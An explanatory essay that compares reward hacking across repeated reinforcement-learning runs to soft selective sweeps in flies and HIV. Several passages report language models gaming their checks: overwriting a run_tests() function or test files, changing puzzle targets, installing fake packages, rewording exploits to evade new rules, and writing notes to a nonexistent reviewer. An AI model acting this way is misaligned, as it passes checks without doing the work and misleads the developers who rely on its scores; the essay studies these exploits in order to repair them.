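# Soft sweeps and reward hacking: does fixing an exploit in one training run remove it from others?

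## The question, and the biology and machine learning it needs

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning model earns a high score in training without doing the task its developers intended. It is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers often repeat this stage with different settings or just different random choices, and the same trick can appear independently in several runs. This resembles what population geneticists call a soft sweep, in which the same useful mutation arises several times in a population and spreads from each origin. The comparison is relevant to developers who find and fix a trick in one run and need to know whether they have also removed it from the others.

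In *SimHack*, for example, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on 992 medium and hard problems from the coding site LeetCode. Each prompt told the model that the function run_tests() would check its answer, but did not show the function. The scoring program had a flaw. If the model's answer included a function with that name, the program ran the model's version, and passing it earned as much as passing the real tests. A model could therefore earn that reward for a wrong solution by including a test that accepts anything.

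Deng and colleagues ran each of their eight main training recipes ten times, but did not try to fix any exploits. Suppose a company has ten such runs, and in several of them the model has learned to overwrite the tests. Its engineers notice this in one run and fix what they saw. What happens to the trick in the other nine runs depends on what the engineers changed, how far along those runs are, and what counts as the same trick.

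### Mutations, backgrounds and sweeps

A mutation is a change in an organism's genetic material, which its offspring can inherit. It arises in one individual, next to whatever variants that individual already carries. Those neighbours are its genetic background, and a block of neighbouring variants that offspring inherit together is a haplotype. In a selective sweep, a mutation that helps its carriers survive or reproduce becomes more common over the generations, and so do the variants beside it.

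Pennings and Hermisson (2006), in *Soft Sweeps III*, call a sweep hard if only the descendants of a single copy of the mutation take part, and soft if several copies contribute. Those copies may already be in the population before the mutation becomes useful, which geneticists call standing variation, or the mutation may keep arising, or arriving with migrants, during the sweep. How often that happens depends on population size and the mutation rate.

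Messer and Petrov, in *Population genomics of rapid adaptation by soft selective sweeps*, give an example from fruit flies. A change of one DNA letter in the gene Ace makes the flies more resistant to common pesticides. Resistant flies in North America carry this change on a haplotype that is also common among the non-resistant flies there. Resistant flies in Australia carry the same change on a haplotype that is common in Australia but rare in North America. The mutation therefore seems to have arisen at least twice, and killing every resistant fly in North America would not have removed the resistant flies in Australia.

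The number of backgrounds can be much larger. Romero, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Haplotype and diversity signatures of ultra-soft selective sweeps in HIV-1*, studied ten people whose HIV escaped an antibody treatment. They matched the viral sequences to simulations and estimated that in most of the ten, the escape mutations sat on 20 or more genetic backgrounds. The virus became resistant while keeping nearly all of its earlier diversity. Garud (2023), in *Understanding soft sweeps*, links one mutation appearing nearly simultaneously on independent haplotypes to traits that people are trying to eliminate: resistance to antibiotics, malaria drugs and insecticides.

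Training runs differ from a single population because each run keeps its own copy of the model, so a run that has found an exploit cannot crowd out a run that has not. The ten runs are more like ten isolated fly populations than one. Messer and Petrov also note that when a mutation arises separately in distant places, the sweep can be hard in each local sample but soft in a sample that pools them.

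### What happens in a training run

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the training loop, which repeats many times. The developers take prompts that represent the tasks they care about, the model generates a batch of answers, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the better answers more likely. Each attempt at a prompt is called a rollout, and its score is the reward. For chat, the scorer is often a second model that imitates human preferences; for code, it is usually a program that runs tests.

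The arithmetic explains why a rare trick can take over. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) uses the same run_tests() loophole and the same scoring rule as Deng and colleagues: 0.5 for code that compiles, plus 3.0 if the answer passes either the real tests or the model's own. Imagine sixteen rollouts on a hard problem. Fifteen compile but fail, and earn 0.5 each. One overwrites the tests and earns 3.5. The training algorithm in both studies, GRPO, compares each rollout with the others on the same prompt:

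advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group's mean reward is about 0.69. The exploit's reward is nearly four standard deviations above the mean, and each failure's is about a quarter of a standard deviation below it, so the update strongly reinforces overwriting tests. An honest solution in the exploit's place would have been reinforced just as strongly. If all sixteen rollouts had failed with the same reward, the update would not have reinforced or discouraged any of them.

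Much therefore depends on which rollouts a run samples, and that is partly chance. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, but which choices it covers varies between papers. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), three runs share a starting model, data and settings, and the seed controls the order of the data and the sampling of rollouts. The three runs in *WinDOM* (2026) begin from byte-identical weights, but the seed also picks the 8,000 prompts that each run trains on, so the runs differ in their tasks as well as in their other random choices. Deng and colleagues treat the order of prompts as part of the recipe, yet their repeated runs of one recipe still differed in onset, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole.

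None of this would matter if the reward measured exactly what developers want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and a test suite is also a proxy because it checks a program's behaviour on only some inputs. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected score under the proxy can never lower the expected score under the true reward. Across all possible randomised strategies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of the two is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Useful unhackable pairs do exist for restricted sets of strategies, so the theorem does not show that every test suite is hackable, but it is a reason not to assume that a reward with one loophole closed has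 no others.

### Three meanings of "the same exploit"

A loophole is a flaw in the reward or its test code, and an exploit is a behaviour that uses that flaw. In the ten-run case, the loophole is that the scoring program accepts a run_tests() function from the model. All runs in which the model gains reward this way have the same exploit, in the broadest sense of "same".

The runs may still carry out the exploit differently. Deng and colleagues built their detector to catch test functions that approve a placeholder answer, reject the known correct solution, or check less than the real tests do. One run might write an empty function and another a handful of easy checks. Both are variants of one exploit, but a filter for empty functions would catch only the first.

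It can be hard to tell a variant of a loophole from a new one. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle, to reach a target number using a given set of numbers, with the puzzle in one file and its test in another. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it almost always rewrote the test file to approve everything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct instead left the test alone and changed the target to a number it could reach. These could count as one loophole, since the model may edit both files, or as two. Counting two is safer when planning a repair, because locking the test file would stop only the larger model's trick. The comparison cannot show how much runs would vary by seed alone, because the models differ in size and the larger one had first been trained on worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating.

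Geneticists have a similar counting problem. Messer and Petrov describe an HIV patient whose virus became drug-resistant when one amino acid in an enzyme changed from lysine to asparagine. Before treatment, every sampled virus had AAA at that position in the gene. Afterwards, some had AAC and others AAT, which both code for asparagine. A lab test for AAT alone would have missed the viruses with AAC, even though both versions produce the same protein.

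A looser sense is that a model has picked up a general tendency to look for loopholes. Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on HumanEval, an ordinary programming benchmark, and found a different form of exploit-like behaviour there. The models copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers that would satisfy them. The puzzle files were gone, so whatever carried over was not a habit of editing those files.

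Studies differ even in how they count exploits. Khalifa and colleagues count a rollout as an exploit only if it passes the test and fails the real task. Deng and colleagues also count one that solves the problem correctly while supplying a rigged test. If every rollout in a run did this, the run's exploit rate would be 0% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

### What a fix can reach

The engineers in the ten-run case could train the affected model further until it stops overwriting tests. This is a model fix, meaning that it changes one model's weights and leaves the scoring program as it was. Returning to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the model began overwriting tests, also changes only that model.

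Or they could change the scoring. Suppose they reject every answer that contains the text "def run_tests", the usual way to define that function in Python. This is a surface patch, because a program can name a function run_tests in other ways, and the scoring program would still run it. A mechanism patch would keep the real tests somewhere the model's code cannot alter and run only those. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports a repair of this type, which isolated protected test files and restored them before scoring so that a model's edits could not affect the result.

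Some evidence supports this distinction. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated regulations and added a written rule against each successful exploit. Many of the new rules blocked an exploit's wording but not its mechanism, and in simulations of drug patents and credit cards the models kept using the old scheme, reworded to comply with the new rule. Written rules are easier to evade than locked files, so the result may overstate how easily a model could evade a patch to test code.

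A sound mechanism patch still closes only the loophole it addresses. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that requires a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models passed its checks by installing fake packages, starting a fake process, or replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints them. Checking that the program is genuine would not detect the fake packages.

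For the other nine runs, the choice of fix matters together with their stage:

| Response to the first run | Runs already trained | Runs in progress | Runs not yet started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fix | No change | No change; the exploit still earns reward | The loophole is still there to find |
| Surface patch | Weights stay as they are | The observed variant stops paying; others may not | Any variant the patch misses can still pay |
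| Mechanism patch | Weights stay as they are | This loophole stops paying, though the habit may linger | This loophole offers nothing to learn; others may |

A finished model no longer receives reward, so patching the scoring program can't change its behavior. The exploit may then fail on the repaired tests, but the model may keep attempting it, there or anywhere else with a similar flaw. A patch affects a run in progress only once that run switches to the patched version.

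Future runs are a further difficulty because a loophole can be open before any run has used it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a dedicated agent to attack its training environments, and the agent found many exploit paths never observed in training. *MiMo-V2.6* had also added examples based on earlier reward hacking to a stage before reinforcement learning. A model fix at that stage reaches more runs than usual, because every run that starts from the corrected model inherits it.

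Developers do combine these measures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after signs of reward hacking, including notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The company resumed training from a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments to keep the model from learning it again.

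That account follows one run, and no published study appears to take a fix prompted by one run and measure the same exploit in the others. Deng and colleagues repeat the training runs but don't test a fix. Zhong and colleagues repair and attack again, but they instruct their models to cheat rather than train them to. Liu and colleagues combine training with repair, but they apply each patch to the same training process that produced the exploit. Any answer therefore has to draw on partial tests like these. The missing experiment could use ordinary methods. It would start ten runs of one recipe with different seeds, patch the scoring program when the first run reaches onset, and track the exploit in the other nine. Deng and colleagues report that a run of their larger model takes about 49 GPU-hours.

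## How one mutation spreads from several origins: theory and living populations

The number of origins in a sweep depends mainly on how often the useful mutation arises. Population geneticists have a formula for this and have compared it with cases of pesticide resistance in insects and drug resistance in viruses.

### The model

An allele is one version of a gene, or of a single position in the DNA. It reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. Pennings and Hermisson, in *Soft Sweeps II*, start with a population in which everyone carries an old allele, b. A new allele, B, gives its carriers an advantage s. If s is 0.05, they leave about 5% more offspring than individuals with b. In each generation, every individual with b has a small probability u of mutating to B. The model leaves out mutation from B back to b and recombination, the exchange of DNA between chromosomes,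 which could move B from one genetic background to another.

The most important quantity in the model is the population mutation parameter:

Θ = 2Nu

N is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population in which chance would shift gene frequencies as much as it does in the real one. At the start, about Nu new copies of B arise per generation, and Θ is twice that, or 2Nu. If N is 500,000 and u is one in ten million, a new copy appears every 20 generations on average and Θ is 0.1. For species that carry two copies of each gene, such as flies and humans, Θ is 4Nu.

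B can be any of several mutations with the same useful effect. If losing a gene helps an organism, for example, any mutation that breaks the gene counts as B, and u is the combined rate of all these mutations. Pennings and Hermisson therefore expect soft sweeps both in very large populations and in smaller ones where many different mutations count as B.

B can reach fixation in a soft sweep or a hard one. When it does so in a soft sweep, every individual carries B, but no single background has reached fixation, because some individuals inherited B from one origin and some from another. If B stops at 60% of the population, the sweep is partial, and it can also be hard or soft.

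### Counting the origins

Suppose a researcher samples ten individuals after the sweep and traces their copies of B back through the generations. Two of these lines of descent may meet in a common ancestor, which geneticists call coalescence. Or a line may reach an individual in which b mutated to B, and there it ends, at an origin. When k lines remain and a fraction x of the population carries B, the chances in any one generation are approximately:

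coalescence: k(k − 1) / 2Nx

mutation: kΘ(1 − x) / 2Nx

The chances of coalescence and mutation both rise as x falls. When few individuals carry B, two lines are more likely to share a parent, and new mutants make up a larger share of the carriers. Mutation matters mostly while B is rare, when 1 − x is close to 1, so Pennings and Hermisson drop the factor 1 − x. The odds of coalescence against mutation are then k − 1 to Θ for any x.

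All n sampled individuals share one origin only if every event is a coalescence until a single line remains. Multiplying those chances gives:

P(one origin) = 1/(1 + Θ) × 2/(2 + Θ) × … × (n − 1)/(n − 1 + Θ)

For ten individuals and Θ = 1, the fractions are 1/2, 2/3 and so on up to 9/10, and their product is 1/10. The chance of a soft sweep in the sample is therefore 90%. Other values follow in the same way:

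| Θ | Soft sweep in a sample of 2 | Sample of 10 | Sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 24% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |

The same odds also determine how many origins a sample contains and how many individuals belong to each. The Ewens sampling formula, which geneticists already used for mutations that neither help nor harm, gives this distribution. It applies here because x has cancelled out, so the odds don't depend on how B spread. The formula is easiest to picture if individuals are added to the sample one at a time. When the sample already has i individuals, the next has a new origin with probability Θ/(i + Θ). Otherwise it shares the origin of an earlier individual picked at random.

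Origins that are already common therefore tend to gain more members. If a sample of ten contains exactly two origins, the most likely split is nine to one, which occurs 39% of the time, compared with 7% for an even split. A small sample can easily miss the rarer origin and make a soft sweep look hard.

Pennings and Hermisson checked the formula against simulated populations of 500,000, usually with 100,000 runs for each setting. The formula slightly overestimates the chance of a soft sweep, but the error is small if the sweep was fast and recent. As a rule of thumb, soft sweeps are rare when Θ is below 0.01, hard and soft sweeps both occur when it is between 0.01 and 1, and almost every sweep is soft when it is above 1.

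Migrants can also supply B. The formula still holds with 2Nm in place of Θ, where m is the chance that a migrant carrying B replaces a given individual in one generation. When groups exchange so few migrants that 2Nm is less than Θ, each group is likely to adapt through its own mutation, as the flies in North America and Australia seem to have done.

### Whether strong selection makes sweeps harder

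The formula does not contain s because a stronger advantage has two effects that offset each other. It shortens the sweep, which leaves less time for a second mutation, but it also makes each new copy more likely to survive. Most new copies of even a useful mutation disappear within a few generations because their carriers happen to leave no offspring. While B is rare, a copy's chance of avoiding this is about 2s.

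Pennings and Hermisson give an example with Θ = 0.01, a population of two million and an s of 0.00025. The sweep takes about 55,000 generations, during which the mutation recurs about 276 times. Each new copy has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of surviving. Doubling s would roughly halve the sweep's length and double each copy's chance of surviving, so the expected number of surviving origins would barely change.

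This balance depends on the population staying a steady size. In *Soft Selective Sweeps in Complex Demographic Scenarios*, Wilson, Petrov and Messer modelled populations that repeatedly crash and recover. A crash can eliminate every lineage of B except the most common, which turns a soft sweep into a hard one. Lineages under strong selection become common sooner, so they are more likely to survive the next crash. Strong selection therefore makes soft sweeps more likely in these populations.

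The effect reverses when selection is extremely strong. In *The clarifying role of time series data in the population genetics of HIV*, Feder, Pennings and Petrov (2021) simulated a mutation with s = 10, which gives its carriers eleven times as many offspring as the others. With Θ = 0.1, the mutation reached half the population within 30 generations in 93% of runs. Of those sweeps, 87% were hard, because the first successful copy had usually taken over before a second could establish itself.

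### Copies that already exist

So far, B has arisen only after it became useful. But some flies may carry a resistance mutation before anyone sprays. While recurrent mutation always produces independent origins, these earlier copies, which are part of the population's standing variation, may share an ancestor, as Pennings and Hermisson point out in *Soft Sweeps III*. If descendants of several such copies spread, the sweep is soft by their definition, even if the mutation happened only once.

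Having many copies of a mutation already present does not guarantee a soft sweep either. *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps* (Jensen, 2014) cites a calculation by the geneticists Orr and Betancourt for a population of 10,000, in which a mutation first reduces fitness by 5% and then, after the environment changes, raises it by 1%. About 20 copies exist when the change comes. If the mutation takes over, all of its carriers descend from one of those copies 96% of the time, because chance eliminates the others. Several copies become more likely to succeed than one only when the population exceeds 150,000 and more than 300 copies are present.

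Jensen argues that this makes soft sweeps from standing variation unlikely in many species, since most known resistance mutations are harmful, and therefore rare, before the drug or pesticide arrives. But the calculation depends heavily on the size of the later benefit. If the mutation raised fitness by 50% instead of 1%, the expected number of successful copies would be about 50 times higher. A mutation that protects against a lethal chemical may well be that beneficial.

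### Insecticide resistance in fruit flies

The Ace gene codes for an enzyme that nerve cells need. Two common classes of insecticide, which came into use in the 1950s and 1960s, work by disabling that enzyme. *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation at Single Sites* (Karasov, Messer and Petrov, 2010) compared about 1,500 DNA letters of the gene in 93 fly strains to find out how flies became resistant. Nine strains came from Africa, where the species evolved. Ten came from Europe, Asia and the Americas and dated from before the 1950s. The other 74 were recent strains from North America and Australia. Karasov and colleagues estimated that about 40% of modern flies in North America and Australia carry at least one resistance mutation.

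The sequences suggested a third origin in Africa, besides those in North America and Australia, because one resistant African strain had the mutation on a genetic background similar to those of non-resistant African flies.

A single mutation could end up on several haplotypes if recombination or further mutations altered the DNA around it during the sweep. Karasov and colleagues calculated that the chance of this producing a second haplotype in at least 2% of the population was below 1%, even though they assumed weaker selection than the flies probably experienced.

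They then simulated 1,500 generations of evolution, or about 50 years, with many combinations of selection strength, recombination and migration. In the real flies, the same mutation appeared on several haplotypes, and one allele combined three resistance mutations. The simulations commonly produced both patterns only when Θ was close to 1. Earlier estimates for fruit flies had put Θ near 0.01, a value at which soft sweeps should be rare.

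Karasov and colleagues attribute the gap to how geneticists usually estimate population size, which is from genetic diversity that built up over a very long time. A few crashes can keep that diversity low. If there were ten billion flies 90% of the time and 100,000 the rest of the time, the usual method would give an effective population of about a million. But resistance spread within 50 years, and the population may have been far larger during that period.

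Jensen doubts this because most other evidence points to a much smaller effective population. Jensen also argues that different resistance alleles would not coexist for long. One resistance mutation gives moderate protection against about 75% of organophosphates, one of the two classes of insecticide, while three or more give strong protection against nearly all of them, so flies with the best combination should eventually replace the rest.

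That would leave a single origin only if the best combination arose once. In one simulation by Karasov and colleagues with Θ = 1, the three-mutation allele itself spread on two haplotypes. In malaria parasites, according to Pennings and Hermisson, an allele with two mutations that protect against the drug pyrimethamine arose three times in Africa, but the more resistant allele with three mutations seems to have arisen only once.

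### Searching whole genomes

Ace is one gene under unusually strong selection, so it cannot show how common soft sweeps are in general. Several groups have therefore searched whole genomes for their traces. In *Recent Selective Sweeps in North American Drosophila melanogaster* (2015), Garud, Messer and colleagues searched fly genomes for unexpectedly common haplotypes and judged all 50 of their strongest candidates to be soft sweeps. In *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome* (2017), Schrider and Kern trained a machine-learning classifier on simulated sweeps, applied it to six human populations, and attributed the vast majority of recent human adaptation to soft sweeps.

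Other processes, such as population crashes and the mixing of previously separate populations, can leave similar traces. Harris, Sackman and Jensen (2018), in *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II*, simulated such histories to see whether the methods could distinguish them from sweeps. On the measure that Garud and colleagues had used to find sweeps in flies, simulations without selection scored at least as high as soft sweeps more than half the time. When the classifier used on human genomes was trained on the wrong population history, it correctly identified fewer than 5% of strong hard sweeps and labelled nearly half of them soft.

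In reply, Garud, Messer and Petrov (2021), in *Detection of hard and soft selective sweeps*, noted that their method had detected three known soft sweeps, including the one at Ace, and that the top 50 candidates looked much more like soft sweeps than hard ones. Johri, Stephan and Jensen (2022), in *Soft selective sweeps*, answered that a good match to a soft sweep proves little if other histories could produce the same pattern. They wanted researchers to first build a model of the population without sweeps, including harmful mutations and uneven recombination, and then look for patterns it fails to explain.

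This criticism applies most strongly to genome-wide searches, where nobody knows beforehand which mutation was useful or when. It applies less to Ace, because we know the resistance mutations and when the insecticides came into use. We can therefore reasonably accept that resistance at Ace arose several times without settling how often other genes evolve this way.

### Drug resistance in HIV

HIV can be studied more closely because each patient carries a separate population of the virus, a generation lasts about a day, and doctors can take repeated samples. As treatment improved, a patient's chance of developing resistance within a year of starting it fell from over 80% in the early 1990s to under 10% in the early 2010s, according to Feder, Pennings and Petrov. If better drugs made resistance mutations rarer, the remaining cases of resistance should more often be hard sweeps.

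Feder, Rhee and colleagues (2016), in *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps*, tested this with viral sequences sampled between 1989 and 2013 from 6,717 patients, each of whom had received a single drug regimen. Most laboratories had sequenced each patient's viruses together, so a position where the viruses differed could appear as an ambiguous letter. The team measured diversity by counting these letters, after confirming in another 740 patients that the count closely tracked differences between individually sequenced viruses.

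A hard sweep should remove much of the virus's diversity, because every survivor inherits the same background. A soft sweep should remove little. For each additional resistance mutation, the team therefore measured how much diversity fell:

| Drug regimen | Loss of diversity per resistance mutation |
|---|---|
| Older reverse-transcriptase drugs only | 4.3% |
| The same, plus a newer type of reverse-transcriptase drug | 13.6% |
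| Protease inhibitor, unboosted | 4.3% |
| Protease inhibitor, boosted with a second drug | 30.3% |

In both pairs, the second regimen is more effective. The same trend appeared across individual treatments. With a treatment that suppressed the virus in half of patients, viruses with three resistance mutations were about as diverse as those with none. With one that worked in 80% of patients, viruses with three mutations had 54% fewer ambiguous letters than those with none. The team reported in a 2017 correction that fixing mistakes in 140 of the sequences did not substantially change the conclusions.

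Better drugs might make sweeps harder by reducing the supply of resistant viruses. They could shrink the viral population faster, leave fewer viruses able to reproduce, or require the virus to combine several mutations before it becomes resistant. The data could not show which of these mattered most.

Harris and colleagues objected that the same pattern could arise without soft sweeps. A better drug kills more of the virus, which by itself reduces diversity. In their simulations, each tenfold reduction in the number of surviving viruses cut the remaining variation at least tenfold. A better drug may also give resistant viruses a larger advantage, so they spread faster and recombination has less time to move the mutation onto other genetic backgrounds. When they simulated hard sweeps with selection coefficients of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, the average loss of diversity per mutation was 1.3%, 10.5%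 and 18.0%, respectively.

Feder, Pennings and Petrov replied that resistance to the early drugs spread far too quickly for this. In a trial of the drug 3TC alone, one resistance mutation reached more than half of the viruses within four weeks, or about 28 generations, in 16 of 20 patients. Even the largest advantage Harris and colleagues simulated would not carry a new mutation that far in that time. Feder and colleagues' simulations matched the trial only with an s of about 1 and a Θ above 0.1. Soft sweeps were also most common under those conditions.

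The most direct evidence comes from a mutation that replaces lysine with asparagine, which HIV can encode as either AAC or AAT. *Loss and Recovery of Genetic Diversity in Adapting Populations of HIV* (Pennings, Kryazhimskiy and Wakeley, 2014) reports that 7 of the 17 patients in whom this mutation took over had both versions at the same time. Moving a mutation between genetic backgrounds cannot turn one version into the other, so resistance must have arisen at least twice in each of those seven patients. The true number may be higher, because two separate changes to AAT would look like one.

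Johri and colleagues objected to the definition of a soft sweep that Feder, Pennings and Petrov used in their simulations. A sweep counted as soft if a second version of the mutation had reached 5% when the versions together passed 50%. When Johri and colleagues followed similar populations for another 30 generations, one version had often taken over, especially when one had a larger advantage. They argued that harmful mutations elsewhere in the genome could create such a difference even between lineages whose resistance mutations were equally useful. They did not dispute that resistance can arise repeatedly in one patient, and they called RNA viruses such as HIV the most likely place to find soft sweeps.

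Real infections vary in the same way. Williams and Pennings (2020), in *Drug Resistance Evolution in HIV in the Late 1990s*, examined repeated samples from 118 patients and found hard sweeps, soft sweeps, and sweeps that became harder or softer over time.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how long several lineages coexist. That matters for inferring a sweep's history from DNA many generations later, but less for stopping resistance while it spreads, because a second lineage that would eventually have lost to the first can still take over if treatment removes the first. Jensen describes an experiment by Lee and Marx in which up to 17 beneficial mutations spread at once in a population of bacteria before one displaced the rest, so removing the leader early would have left up to 16 competitors.

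### When populations reliably recover

The HIV results suggest that soft sweeps should be common where resistance is likely and rare where it is not. Wilson, Pennings and Petrov (2017), in *Soft Selective Sweeps in Evolutionary Rescue*, worked out this relationship for a population that is dying out and can survive only if a useful mutation spreads. Let Λ be the expected number of such mutations that arise and establish themselves in time. If they do so independently, then:

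P(rescue) = 1 − e^(−Λ)

P(rescue by exactly one lineage) = Λe^(−Λ)

When Λ is 1, the population survives 63% of the time. It survives through exactly one lineage 37% of the time and through several 26% of the time, so about 42% of rescues are soft. Combining the two equations removes Λ and gives the share of soft rescues directly from the chance of rescue, P:

P(soft, given rescue) = 1 + ((1 − P)/P) × ln(1 − P)

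| Chance of rescue | Share of rescues that are soft |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 99% | 95% |

A treatment's failure rate is therefore a clue to how many resistant lineages each recovered population contains. If 90 of 100 similar populations recover from a pesticide, most of the 90 probably contain several resistant lineages, whereas if only ten recover, most of the ten probably contain just one.

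Wilson, Pennings and Petrov compared these predictions with simulated populations that began with 10,000 individuals. The predictions matched the simulations well when mutations were frequent. When mutations were rare and the population declined slowly, the equations predicted too many soft rescues, because the first resistant lineage often grew large enough to prevent a second from establishing.

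### Acting on the allele or on a lineage

When resistance at a gene like Ace has spread from several origins, one way to reverse it is to stop spraying pesticide. Karasov and colleagues cite estimates that, without pesticide, the resistance alleles reduce a fly's fitness by 5% to 20%. This reduction affects every resistant fly whatever its background, so resistance alleles from all the origins decline together, and nobody has to find each origin.

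If 40% of gene copies are resistant and each copy reduces fitness by 5%, the resistant share would fall to 1% in about 82 generations, or three to four years for these flies. If each copy reduces fitness by 20%, the fall would take about 19 generations, less than a year. These estimates assume that the reduction is the same on every genetic background and that no resistant flies arrive from sprayed fields nearby.

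The other option is to remove one resistant lineage. Suppose every fly is resistant, and 90% inherited the mutation from one origin and 10% from another. If the farmer kills every fly in the larger group and keeps spraying, all the survivors are still resistant. Even if non-resistant flies replace the dead ones, the second lineage starts at 10% and, with a 5% advantage per generation, reaches 90% in about 90 generations.

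After a hard sweep, removing the only lineage would eliminate the allele, but perhaps not for long. In the model by Wilson, Petrov and Messer, the wait for a new mutation that establishes itself is 1/(Θs) generations on average. With s at 0.05, this is 2,000 generations if Θ is 0.01, but only 20 if Θ is 1. Removing lineages therefore works best where the mutation rarely arises, which is also where a single lineage is most likely. A fix to one model likewise acts on only one lineage.

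Changing the environment can also fail if resistance doesn't reduce fitness. Jensen cites a survey of 21 studies, 19 of which found that antibiotic resistance reduced fitness when the antibiotic was absent. But Harris and colleagues point to evidence that some HIV mutations that confer resistance to the newer reverse-transcriptase drugs reduce fitness only slightly, because those drugs bind far from the enzyme's active site. Stopping such a drug removes the mutation's advantage but leaves it with little disadvantage, so resistance could persist for a long time.

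An allele that reduces fitness without spraying may not disappear completely either, because mutation keeps producing new copies. At the mutation rate Karasov and colleagues use, a population of 100 million flies would contain about three copies of a given Ace mutation at any time if each copy reduced fitness by 5%. If the farmer starts spraying again, those copies can begin another sweep.

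## A model of exploits in separate training runs

Repairing a scoring program affects every run that uses it, much as ending spraying affects every resistant fly. But training runs differ from fly populations in some ways that affect what a repair can do. Once we match the terms of the two cases, we can use simple arithmetic to calculate the chance that separate runs find the same exploit, and the training algorithm's formula to calculate how a repair affects a run that has already learned the exploit.

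### Matching the terms

A population corresponds to the model in one run. At each training step, the model has some probability of giving each kind of answer to a prompt, and training changes these probabilities much as selection changes the frequencies of alleles. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this for the GRPO algorithm. They sort the possible answers to a prompt into a few recurring types. If the updates are small and the rollouts numerous, the share of each type follows the replicator equation, a standard description of natural selection:

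rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers of type i, fᵢ is that type's fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness. Types with above-average fitness spread and the others decline. In GRPO, a type's fitness depends on its reward and on how common each type is.

| Genetics | Training | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The model in one run | A population has a definite number of members; a model has only probabilities |
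| Individual | One rollout | A rollout has no offspring; its reward changes the weights behind all later rollouts |
| Generation | One training step | A step can change behaviour on prompts it did not include |
| Useful mutation | An exploit | The starting model can often produce the exploit already |
| Origin | The first rewarded use of an exploit in a run | Later uses in the same run may owe nothing to the first, and no inherited marker would reveal this |
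| Genetic background | Everything else the run's weights encode | Training keeps changing the background while the exploit spreads |
| Fitness | Reward compared with other rollouts on the same prompt | An exploit gains a lot on a hard prompt and little on an easy one |
| Genetic drift | Chance in which rollouts the run samples | The order of prompts adds chance of another kind |
| Migration | Copying weights or training data between runs | It happens only when developers do it |
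| Insecticide | The flawed scoring program | A finished model no longer receives any reward |

Rad and colleagues show that sampling a limited number of rollouts adds noise of the same mathematical form as genetic drift in a finite population. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts per prompt, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts halves it.

The analogy is much looser for mutation. A new mutation disappears for good if its only carrier leaves no offspring, but an exploit that no rollout uses in one step is still in the weights and can turn up in the next. A language model gives almost any text some probability, however small, so an exploit is more like standing variation at a very low frequency than like a new mutation. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, a type that starts with probability exactly zero never appears.

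Inheritance also differs, because a fly passes resistance only to its descendants, while rewarding a model's answer to one prompt can change its answers to others. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the shares of correct, exploiting and other answers on each prompt and includes these effects between prompts. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model. On new recipes with a larger model, its predictions of the median onset were off by about 11% on average. Simulating a run as a set of changing frequencies can therefore work well, provided the simulation includes the effects between prompts.

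### Runs as isolated populations

Separate runs exchange nothing while they train, so they resemble populations that adapt in parallel. Ralph and Coop (2010), in *Parallel adaptation*, modelled a species that covers a large area but whose members move only short distances. A useful mutation spreads outward from the place where it arose. If it spreads slowly enough, an equivalent mutation arises somewhere the first has not yet reached and spreads too. When the two meet, neither has an advantage over the other, so they divide the area into a patchwork. Ralph and Coop give the example of adults' ability to digest milk, which evolved independently in at least three herding populations.

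Patch size depends on how far a mutation is likely to travel before another successful one arises. Higher mutation rates and denser populations make the patches smaller, and faster movement makes them larger. The strength of selection matters much less. Training runs are the extreme case, in which nothing moves between runs and each run is its own patch.

In *Population genetic models for the spatial spread of adaptive variants*, Steiner and Novembre (2022) classify such a patchwork as Messer and Petrov do, as soft overall but hard at any single place. The equations of Rad and colleagues predict something similar inside a run. If several types of answer earn the same reward, the type most common at the start eventually displaces the others. Suppose 60% of a model's exploits replace the tests with an empty function and 40% replace them with a few easy checks. The empty function's share grows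 because the run samples it, and therefore reinforces it, more often.

This depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into changes in the weights. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that under a different rule, natural gradient ascent, equally rewarded behaviours keep their original ratio, so the split would stay at 60 to 40. If Rad and colleagues' prediction holds for real runs, ten runs from one starting model should mostly settle on the same variant, except where two variants start out almost equally common and chance determines the outcome. A surface patch based on one run would then be more likely to work in the others, because the exploit would usually take the same form.

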